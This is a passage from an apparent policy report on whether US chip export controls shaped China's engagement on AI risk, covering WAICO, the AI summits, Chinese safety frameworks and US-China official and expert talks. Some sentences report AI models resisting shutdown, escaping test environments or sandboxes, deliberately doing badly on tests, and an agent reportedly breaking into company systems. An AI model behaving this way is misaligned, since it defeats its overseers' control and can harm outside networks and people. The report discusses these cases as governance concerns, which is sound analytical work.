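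Magliveras (2026), a Greek law professor, analyzes article by article the agreement, which lists four purposes. One is to establish an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development, which is as close as the signatories come to mentioning technology denial. This purpose also covers cooperation in general. Another, devoted entirely to risk, is to address "AI risks, challenges and impacts" together. The other two concern wider access to AI. Neither denial nor risk takes up much of the text.

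WAICO's functions include training, joint research, open-source software, and matching countries that need AI services with countries that supply them. Members will also align their "AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards". Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China and Russia, had already adopted nearly the same wording in a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. WAICO's functions do not include testing frontier models or reporting accidents, although the Council, its decision-making body, could set up a working group to do either. WAICO does not cover military AI.

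WAICO's membership would also limit what it could do about frontier risk. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, lists 37 members, nearly all in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They do not include the United States or any European Union country, and SESEC observes that most have limited technological capabilities. Restrictions on frontier models that only WAICO's members accepted would therefore bind Chinese developers but few other frontier developers.

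Xi gave risk more attention in his speech the day after the signing. Xiao counts safety as one of the speech's four main parts, and MIRI quotes Xi's call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Xi also objected to putting one country's security above that of others, and offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The conference's documents included an action plan on AI ethics, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). A separate government plan covers eight areas, including wider access to computing power, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). China is thus offering other countries computing power, which Washington restricts and which China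 itself has in short supply.

### The AI summits

Britain started a series of international AI summits in 2023, and other governments have hosted the later ones. Because China did not initiate the summit statements, its response to them is better evidence of what it will accept from others than its own proposals are.

| Summit | Latest notable US chip decision | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Tighter chip thresholds, 17 October | Signed the declaration |
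| Seoul, May 2024 | Withdrawal of some licences to supply Huawei, 7 May | Stayed out of the intergovernmental statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule and new checks for chip factories, January | Signed the statement; the United States and Britain did not |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200, 13 January | Endorsed the declaration, as did the United States |

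China signed summit statements within weeks of two broad tightenings of US chip controls and abstained after a much narrower measure. Four summits are too few to prove anything, but this record does not fit a simple rule that more controls lead to fewer signatures.

The Bletchley Declaration was the strongest of the texts China signed. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that it acknowledges potentially catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. China's delegate, Wu Zhaohui, repeated the Initiative's point about equal rights in his speech. Status may have been part of the attraction. *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives* (2023), by the Japanese think tank Asia Pacific Initiative, reports that Chinese media quoted experts who described China as too big to ignore in AI cooperation. On the summit's second day, Britain and like-minded governments agreed with leading companies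 on testing new models, but China was not part of that agreement.

Beijing does not seem to have explained publicly why it stayed out of the Seoul statement six months later. One possible reason is the statement's content. The ministers who signed it agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or otherwise evade human oversight. They also backed cooperation among national AI safety institutes, and China did not have one yet. Beijing had been willing to acknowledge a danger in general terms, but it may have hesitated to discuss where the limits should be.

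The chip controls could also have contributed. But Chinese and American officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI a week after Washington withdrew the Huawei licences, so Beijing was not refusing all talks on the subject. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, also joined the separate corporate pledges in Seoul.

The Paris statement was easier for China to sign because it dealt mostly with access to AI, sustainability and work, which overlap with China's own proposals, and had little on frontier risk. Britain complained that it did not adequately address national security and was not clear enough about how global governance would work in practice. The American refusal to sign also let China appear more cooperative than the United States without giving anything up. The New Delhi declaration was similarly general, and its commitments were voluntary. China's signatures after Bletchley therefore show that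 it still takes part in the summits, but they are little evidence of whether it would accept a limit on its own frontier models.

### Chinese bodies and standards on frontier risk

In February 2025, China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris, a network that serves as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its leaders include prominent scientists such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who warned a few months later that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough, according to MIRI. But the association has no power to stop a company from releasing a model, and much of its known work is representing China's AI safety experts abroad. It makes summit attendance easier but has had no documented effect on what developers do.

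Standards are closer to practice than diplomatic proposals are. The TC260 committee drafts China's cybersecurity standards, including those for AI. SESEC reported that at the committee's standards week in November 2023, which overlapped with the Bletchley summit, an official from China's internet regulator proposed using Xi's Initiative as a guiding framework for new standards. TC260 issued its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and presented it as a way to carry out the Initiative. That version already included the possibility that future systems would copy themselves, acquire resources and try to take control from people. The second version, issued in September 2025, discussed loss of control at greater length.

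TC260 published the third version of its framework in September 2026. In a passage quoted by MIRI, it wrote that AI "has demonstrated a self-accelerating trend", including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and that the technology might develop in ways people can neither anticipate nor control. The framework also covers reports of models that resisted being shut down, escaped from test environments or deliberately did badly on tests. MIRI selected the quoted passage, which does not show how much of the framework concerns such dangers.

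Developers do not have to follow any of this, although the third framework asks them to check safety during training, as Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. Under the binding rules, regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a service offered to the public and require some checks before launch. But Zhao thinks simply publishing a model's weights may not count as offering a service. If so, the binding rules are weakest for the open models that Chinese companies are best known for.

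More guidance followed as AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, became more capable. TC260 issued a guide to using them securely in July 2026 and opened a consultation on developing them securely on 18 September. On 1 September the internet regulator called for vigilance about models escaping sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. By then an OpenAI agent had reportedly escaped during a test and got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, an incident Xiao discusses. The regulator's warning looks much more like a response to events of that kind than to any chip rule.

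The chip controls have therefore not stopped Chinese institutions from studying frontier risk, and the guidance has become more specific while the US has tightened the controls several times. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly found that American and Chinese documents overlapped at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy, based on 44 government and company documents collected in April 2024. They left out international declarations to focus on what each country says at home. They settled disagreements about the degree of overlap by discussion and did not formally measure how consistently they judged it. Most of their categories concern ordinary problems such as unreliable or opaque systems.

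None of this rules out mistrust. TC260 now warns about deception and escape from human oversight, which were among the dangers listed in the Seoul statement that China did not join. Beijing may find these ideas easier to accept in a Chinese document than in one written by the United States and its partners. But models also changed a great deal between May 2024 and September 2026, and TC260 could cite incidents that happened after the Seoul summit. There is still no good public evidence that a Chinese developer has held back a model because of the frameworks.

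### Whether the controls pushed China towards its own forums

One reading is that American export controls drove China to build organisations it can lead. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a digest of Chinese commentary, contrasts an open, inclusive approach led by China with an American one centred on export controls. The other reading is that China preferred to work through the UN and with the Global South long before the controls, and has taken the same approach to AI.

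China's positions before October 2022 mostly support the second reading. In 2011 China, Russia and two Central Asian governments asked the UN to consider a code of conduct for information security. States that accepted it would have promised not to use their dominance in core technologies to undermine other countries' control over their own technologies, to help developing countries close the digital divide, and to support a larger role for the UN in setting the rules. The proposal contained most of what China now says about AI governance, and it came seven years before Washington cut ZTE off from US suppliers.

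In December 2021, before the chip rule, China won a UN General Assembly vote on a resolution that expressed concern about undue restrictions on exporting technology for peaceful uses to developing countries. Most Western governments voted against it.

China was also building its own venues in these years. The World AI Conference dates from 2018, according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. China Daily's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) mentions that the World Internet Conference, another Chinese event, became an international organisation based in Beijing on 12 July 2022. That was three months before the October 2022 chip rule. These examples are weaker evidence than the 2011 code, because the United States had been restricting ZTE and Huawei for years by July 2022. They show that the trend began before the chip rule, but earlier American restrictions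 may have contributed to it.

Before 2022, China did not insist on using its own forums for AI governance. In June 2019 it endorsed the G20's AI principles, which drew heavily on a text by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The United States had put Huawei on the Entity List only the month before.

WAICO goes beyond the old pattern in one respect. In 2023 China wanted the UN to discuss a new institution, but WAICO is an independent body outside the UN, headquartered in Shanghai. Guterres called it a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, but he was a guest at its launch and had little reason to point out the difference. The US chip controls may have contributed to this change. So may China's exclusion from Western groups, and SESEC describes WAICO as a counterpart to the OECD-linked Global Partnership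 on AI. Beijing may also have grown impatient with the UN. Magliveras thinks the UN's current work on AI cannot produce binding rules.

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before Washington launched Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. This order doesn't fit the view, which Xiao reports some people in Washington hold, that WAICO is China's response to Pax Silica. Xi also promoted the idea of WAICO to Asian and Pacific leaders on 1 November 2025, at a meeting mentioned in Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). That was two days after the Busan truce, when relations with Washington were improving.

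US chip controls may have done more to help China recruit members for WAICO than to motivate China to propose it. Washington dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, its worldwide licence requirement, two months before the proposal, but by then many governments had seen how easily their own chip supply could be restricted. The remote-access rule of November 2026 covers chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. All three had already signed the WAICO agreement in July, so the rule cannot explain why they joined. But it gives them a grievance in common with China, and they can cite WAICO's commitment to a "non-discriminatory environment" when they raise it.

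WAICO would hurt work on frontier risk mainly if Beijing used it to replace forums that include the United States. So far China has pursued WAICO alongside those forums. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration while preparing WAICO, and its legislature ratified the WAICO agreement less than two weeks before Xi asked Trump in Shenzhen for closer coordination on AI's safety risks.

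## Government talks between Washington and Beijing on AI risk

American and Chinese officials have held at least two formal rounds of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. The Chinese delegation protested against US chip controls in Geneva, but nobody mentioned them in New York, according to the US trade representative. The two countries' presidents have also discussed AI at summits, where they reached most of the agreements on AI.

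| Meeting | Leading participants | Result on AI | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Biden and Xi | Agreement to hold government talks | Xi complained |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Seth Center and Tarun Chhabra; Yang Tao | An exchange of views | The Chinese side complained |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Xi complained |
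| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Agreement to start a new dialogue | Unclear |
| New York, September 2026 | Scott Bessent and He Lifeng | First round of the new dialogue | Not raised, by the American account |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | A channel for reporting incidents; another round due by November | Not on China's list of results |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | A general pledge to cooperate, and an understanding on military AI that only Washington has described | Not in China's account of Xi's remarks |

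### Woodside and the decision to talk

In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed at a meeting in Woodside, California, to start government talks on AI. Washington had tightened its chip controls four weeks earlier, and Xi complained about them at the meeting. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI between the two governments. The governments did not agree to create one until September 2026.

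Xi agreed to talks on AI risk despite his anger about US chip controls. But he committed to nothing beyond talks, and both presidents wanted a successful summit after a bad year for relations, in which the US Air Force had shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Who went to Geneva

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council led the American side, which included officials from the Commerce Department, the agency that runs the chip controls. Yang Tao, the head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, with officials from the ministries and agencies responsible for industry, science, state planning and the internet.

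With those people in the room, chips were likely to come up. To prevent a negotiation about them, Washington announced beforehand that its technology protection policies were not up for discussion. It also gave the Chinese side new reasons to complain by withdrawing some licences to supply Huawei a week before the talks. On the day of the talks, Biden added another by announcing that he would double the tariff on Chinese semiconductors to 50%.

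### What the two governments published

Each government issued a readout the next day, and both called the talks constructive (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). National Security Council spokesperson Adrienne Watson wrote that the two sides had discussed their approaches to AI safety and that Washington had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". She did not specify the kind of misuse.

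China's Foreign Ministry acknowledged that AI "also poses risks" and said the Chinese side had taken a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure" over AI. "Stern stance" (严正立场) is a stock phrase that Chinese diplomats use for formal protests, so it reveals little about how long or heated the protest was.

Each government publicized its own complaint and left out the other's. Watson did not mention chips, and the Chinese summary, as Keaten and Chan describe it, did not mention misuse. A reader of these texts could conclude that the two sides had a useful discussion of risk and each made one ritual protest.

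### What the American delegates remember

Four people who attended the meeting described it less favorably to the Los Angeles Times in May 2026. They said the American delegation had arrived with high hopes but was quickly disappointed. By their account, Chinese officials dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and soon turned to export controls, which the officials described as another American attempt to hold China back.

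Center gives a similar verdict in a September 2026 radio interview, WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*. He says the Americans took the presidents' instructions seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". He calls the Chinese delegates professional and courteous, but thinks they chose not to take AI risk seriously and reverted to their standard diplomatic approach. He does not mention chips in the interview, so he may see the complaint about export controls as one tactic among several.

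The Americans disagree about why the Chinese side behaved this way. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view any American diplomatic initiative" to limit a capability as a trap. He also thinks they did not share the American belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. Chinese companies were focused on using AI in factories and offices, so warnings about losing control of AI seemed abstract to them.

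Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was so uninterested in AGI or so unaware of its risks. He says that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and complain about their lack of computing power, and that this shortage, not choice, is why China has fallen behind. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said that Americans who think AGI will transform the world find it hard to believe that China is not pursuing it too, and wonder whether its focus on applications is a "fake out".

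Some of China's other actions support Remler's view. Six months before the Geneva talks, China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of loss of control, and four months after the talks its standards committee warned of the same danger. The Chinese government therefore knew of the danger that its delegates reportedly called theoretical. But the delegates may have been sincere. Yang Tao specialized in relations with the United States, and the scientists who had influenced those texts may not have been at the talks.

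### How far to trust the American accounts

These accounts all come from the US side, from people who served in or around the administration that imposed the chip controls, and most date from two years or more after the meeting. If the Chinese delegation came to Geneva in bad faith, Washington did not lose a serious partner by imposing the controls, which is a convenient conclusion for the officials who defended them. Sullivan's use of "any" supports the same conclusion, because it implies that Beijing would have suspected a trap whatever Washington did about chips.

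Center and Remler were also trying to influence new negotiations. The Los Angeles Times interviewed Remler days before Trump's trip to Beijing, and Center spoke the week Xi visited Washington. Both advised caution, and Center wanted Trump's negotiators to expect little, verify any Chinese promise and keep the United States ahead in AI.

The American accounts are probably right about the main facts, though. About five people from the delegation agree on them (Center may be one of the newspaper's four unnamed sources), and the Chinese readout confirms the protest about restrictions. The American accounts are less reliable about what the Chinese side was trying to achieve.

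No member of the Chinese delegation seems to have published an account of the day's talks. The closest Chinese substitute is an article that Sun Chenghao and Zhang Xueyu of Tsinghua University wrote two weeks later. They did not claim to have attended, and they recommended regular talks despite the chip controls.

A Chinese delegate could reasonably argue that Washington restricts chips because it treats computing power as the main limit on what an AI model can do, so a discussion of AI that leaves chips out ignores the part of American AI policy that affects China most. The delegate could also point out that the Americans raised their own grievance, about China's misuse of AI, while ruling out any negotiation on Beijing's. These arguments explain why the Chinese side would raise chips, but not why it would dismiss the danger of losing control of AI, since a government can object to chip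 controls and also worry about that danger.

The Chinese complaint about chip controls seems to have used up time and goodwill at the only round of official AI talks held under Biden. This is the best first-hand evidence that the controls damaged the substance of a safety discussion. None of the accounts describes linkage in the strict sense, since the Chinese side did not cancel the meeting after the Huawei decision and no witness reports an offer to discuss safety in return for chips.

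### Lima and nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi reached a more specific agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported the agreement, so both presidents almost certainly accepted the wording. Unofficial meetings between experts had helped prepare the agreement.

Under the agreement, a military could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision. The wording is therefore narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of the agreement as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Commanders with a few minutes to react might accept the AI's recommendation. The agreement also contains no way to check whether either side is complying.

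Xi criticised "small yard, high fence" at the Lima meeting, and received no relief from the chip controls in exchange for the nuclear statement. Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal that we could actually do something on AI". Both sides gave up little, since neither is likely to have wanted a computer to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The agreement therefore shows that Beijing would accept a text on AI during the chip dispute, at least when the text restricted nothing it wanted to do.

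### The gap in formal talks

After Geneva, the two governments held no formal round of talks on AI for 28 months. When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese account of his talks with Wang Yi listed a second round among the exchanges the two sides planned to hold at a suitable time. That round had not taken place when Biden left office.

Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that their view was "far more laissez-faire" and they did not seem particularly interested. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on AI governance. He said this was because they saw AI as a race with a single winner and wanted to move faster. Sullivan is a political opponent of the administration, but Mehta's remark and Trump's statements against regulation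 support his account.

Washington's lack of interest in talks makes it hard to blame the chip controls for most of the gap. The US tightened the controls in December 2024 and January 2025, then relaxed them for the H20 chip in July 2025 and the H200 in January 2026. Formal talks did not resume promptly after either relaxation, but this is little evidence against the view that Beijing tied talks to the controls, because Washington was not asking for talks for most of that time. At Busan in October 2025, Xi named AI as a promising area for cooperation with the United States.

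### The return to talks in 2026

American interest revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about the model in both capitals had led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump flew to Beijing in May. Shortly before the trip, a senior American official said the form of such a channel was "yet to be determined".

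At the Beijing summit, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, but arranging it took four more months. In July, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). On 7 September, his colleague Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in contact on the subject, according to Xinhua's *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (邵 and 冯, 2026).

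Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York during the eighth round of their economic and trade talks. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the AI discussion was the first held under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

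Unlike the diplomats and security officials who had led the Geneva talks, He Lifeng and Bessent also negotiate over tariffs and minerals, so either could have offered a concession on AI in return for one on trade, or the reverse. This made the new arrangement well suited to exchanging safety cooperation for chips, if Beijing wanted to do so.

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that nobody had brought up the export controls in the AI talks. He had a reason to say this, because members of Congress would have attacked any hint of a bargain over chips. But the Chinese record is consistent with his claim. The Commerce Ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, listed the subjects of the trade talks as tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of earlier arrangements, and mentioned AI separately. Global Times quoted no protest from him about technology restrictions,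 whereas the Foreign Ministry had publicized its protest in 2024.

The Chinese side probably kept quiet about the controls because something other than the American negotiating position had changed. Washington had ruled out negotiating over the controls, but it had said much the same before Geneva, and the Chinese delegation raised them there anyway.

In an interview carried by WVIA, Center says that more Chinese researchers now take AI risks seriously, that China's leaders discuss them more openly, and that having several capable models gives China confidence. But he suspects that Beijing might let the United States agonize over safety while Chinese companies sell their models around the world. He thinks a grand treaty to slow AI is unlikely, but that cooperation could work on a few narrow risks to national security.

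### The dialogue and the incident channel

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the two governments also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

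Washington and Beijing used different terms for AI. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News. Three days after the visit, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was still calling the talks an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo replied that China would keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN to remain the main channel.

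Bessent explained the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge. The channel would let each government alert the other to serious incidents.

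For example, suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese investigators would trace the intrusion to the United States and might take it for a state attack. A prompt warning from Washington, with technical details to help the Chinese shut the agent out, could prevent retaliation. But the Americans would have to admit the failure quickly, and the Chinese would have to believe the warning. Bessent's description does not specify which incidents would count as serious, how soon a government would have to report one, or who would respond.

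China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he called for more cooperation in trade, science and culture and for both sides to manage their differences. The article reports no remarks by him on AI risk or chip controls. It also reports that Bessent planned to make "super intelligence" a priority in his talks with Chinese officials in Shenzhen.

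### Shenzhen, three days after a new chip rule

The US issued its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November. Trump and Xi met on 19 November for about an hour, followed by an unplanned lunch. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump, and their departments had helped draft the latest restrictions, according to The Straits Times. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Washington's chief negotiator on AI safety was therefore also responsible for the new chip restriction.

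Beijing did not respond by withholding cooperation on AI at the summit. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to the Chinese readout, both sides also pledged to cooperate more on AI.

The most important claim about the meeting comes from Bessent alone. He told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It could apply to a drone swarm choosing its own targets or to an automated system that orders a missile strike.

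However, the reported agreement on human control does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two governments could have included it in the joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen that same day. The declaration's subjects included nuclear risk, UN reform, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Xi's published remark about human control concerns AI in general, so it is consistent with Bessent's claim but does not confirm it.

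Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. They would have to decide which military actions are "major" and how much a human must do. A commander who approves 200 targets in an hour is involved in every decision, but cannot have considered each one properly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. A strict requirement for human judgment would slow those decisions somewhat, which may be one reason nobody has written one down.

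At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said that the United States and China could work together on safeguards, but also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He signalled that he would keep the restrictions on advanced chips but might allow sales of older ones, and he accepted that China would make its own chips if it could not buy them. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, concluded that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead.

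That accurately describes the American position, which Anthropic and several former officials openly recommend. Beijing's conduct in Shenzhen suggests that it is willing to talk on those terms. It is less clear whether Beijing would accept limits on its own models under them, and no official meeting so far seems to have tested this.

### The round due in November

The two governments had promised another round of the dialogue by November. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported that they had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade consultations. That report is the only source for the date, which would have been awkward for American officials because it was the day after Thanksgiving. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, proposed in a 24 November opinion article in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.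 A caption beside the article still described the round as due that month.

It was unclear in early December whether the round had taken place. Bessent and his counterparts may have treated their discussions in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, or officials may have postponed the round or met without announcing it. A statement from Beijing that it had postponed the round because of the chip rule would be the first clear case of linkage in the official talks, but none has come to light.

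Even a postponement of the AI dialogue would not show that the chip rule caused it. VOA reported that on 25 November Washington announced a plan for new tariffs, including a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. The AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, so a dispute over tariffs could delay it as easily as a dispute over chips.

Other official contacts continued after the rule. Military officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. A new working group on farm trade held its first talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry described the talks as "candid, in-depth, and constructive". Beijing therefore did not respond to the chip rule by suspending all working-level talks, though it may still have suspended those on AI.

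The military talks also show that safety agreements can stall for reasons unrelated to chips. Beijing revealed after Xi's visit to Washington that the two armed forces have been working on a memorandum on preventing accidents. The Korea Times reports that progress has been slow because American officials disagree among themselves.

### Before the Miami summit

Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. On 3 December the meeting was still days away, so any results on AI were not yet known. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, tried to reassure Beijing that week during a discussion in Washington organized by the Richard Nixon Foundation. He said that Washington was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" and that he thought the Chinese understood that Americans were not trying to put their hands around China's throat.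 He was talking about military strategy, but the Chinese term for a chokepoint uses almost the same image.

The presidents will have to divide their time in Miami between AI and trade issues. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, they have yet to settle when their agreed tariff cuts will begin, and Beijing wants to discourage further chip controls before a new Congress takes office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that many Democrats in that Congress want tighter limits on the most advanced chips.

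## Unofficial dialogues between Chinese and American experts

Unofficial (Track II) dialogues between Chinese and American experts continued after each of Washington's main rounds of chip controls from 2022 to 2025. One group met five times during the 28-month gap in official AI talks after Geneva. Participants in a dialogue on the digital economy discussed chips and published recommendations about them. Chips hardly appear in the public records of the dialogues on AI risk, though a Chinese organiser says sanctions made her group's talks harder.

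### How a Track II dialogue works

A think tank or university in each country usually convenes the dialogue and picks its own delegation of former officials, retired officers, scholars and sometimes company staff. Foundations often fund the meetings. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS, for example, have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, with funding from the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation. The two teams meet in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

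The discussions are private. Under the usual rule, participants may repeat an idea afterwards but not say who proposed it. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at the think tank New America, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a consensus that would become public.

Chris Meserole, who helped found the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, described some of its methods in Brookings' 2025 webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. The memos gave each side evidence that the other understood the dangers, which weakened one reason to cut corners and rush its own military systems into service. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution also wrote scenarios about accidents that either country could have caused,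 and at some meetings Chinese and American participants played on the same team.

Participants pass ideas to governments by briefing officials or publishing recommendations. R. David Edelman of MIT, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" and can adopt an idea or walk away from it. He adds that officials rarely have time to do long studies themselves.

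Officials can also start the process themselves. Beijing cut off military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council at the time, told KPBS that the US side used Track II meetings to float ideas for restarting the talks, then negotiated through official channels. Beran has an interest in the reputation of such dialogues because she is about to become president of the National Committee on US-China Relations, which runs them, but she was describing her own government's actions.

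### Whether the meetings continued

The table shows when each of three series next met after Washington tightened its controls.

| US measure | Brookings and Tsinghua | International Dialogues on AI Safety | National Committee, digital economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | September 2023 at the latest | Not yet started | December 2023 at the latest |
| October 2023 rule | February 2024 | March 2024 at the latest | December 2023 |
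| December 2024 and January 2025 rules | February 2025 | July 2025 | October 2025 |
| March 2025 listings and April 2025 halt to H20 sales | November 2025 | July 2025 | October 2025 |

The Brookings–Tsinghua group held its last known meeting before the October 2022 rule in April 2022 (CISS, 2022). Its rounds came about six months apart on average both before and after that meeting. However, the group met only once between April 2022 and September 2023, and not at all between February and November 2025. Both slow periods included new chip controls, but the first also included the Taiwan crisis, China's pandemic travel restrictions and the balloon incident, and the second also included the tariff war.

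The Tsinghua centre also kept talking to Americans in 2025. On 3 April it held an online dialogue with the Carnegie Endowment, with a session on AI cooperation and competition, according to CISS (2025). This was nine days after the March Entity List additions and a day after Trump announced his worldwide tariffs.

### From weapons to loss of control

In its early years, the Brookings–Tsinghua group mostly discussed weapons. CISS (2023) reported that participants at a September 2023 meeting in Milan worked through cases involving drone swarms and language models. An Anthropic manager chaired that session. A researcher from China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the US Entity List since 2015, helped close the meeting.

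The agenda has since moved towards frontier risk. In Munich in February 2025, a month after new American chip rules, the group discussed more than 20 terms, including catastrophic and existential risk (CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025)). In Dubai that November, it discussed loss of control and how to rank risks by severity (CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025)). In Munich in February 2026, it discussed how to prevent loss of control and how terrorists or other non-state groups might misuse AI, according to CISS (2026).

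The participants therefore talked more about frontier risk while Washington tightened the controls. Advances in AI are the most likely reason. CISS's summaries of these four rounds do not mention chips, but they are only a few paragraphs long and could easily have left out a complaint about them.

The published results are modest for seven years of work, and the main one is a glossary first released in August 2024. For its first six terms, the teams compared definitions from their own governments' agencies instead of writing a shared one. Dong Ting, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, said that discussing phrases such as "meaningful human control" showed the teams why they understood them differently. The teams added terms about AI risk in 2025, and each side defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The glossary could prevent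 a misunderstanding in a crisis, but it does not commit either side to safety testing.

### The scientists' statements

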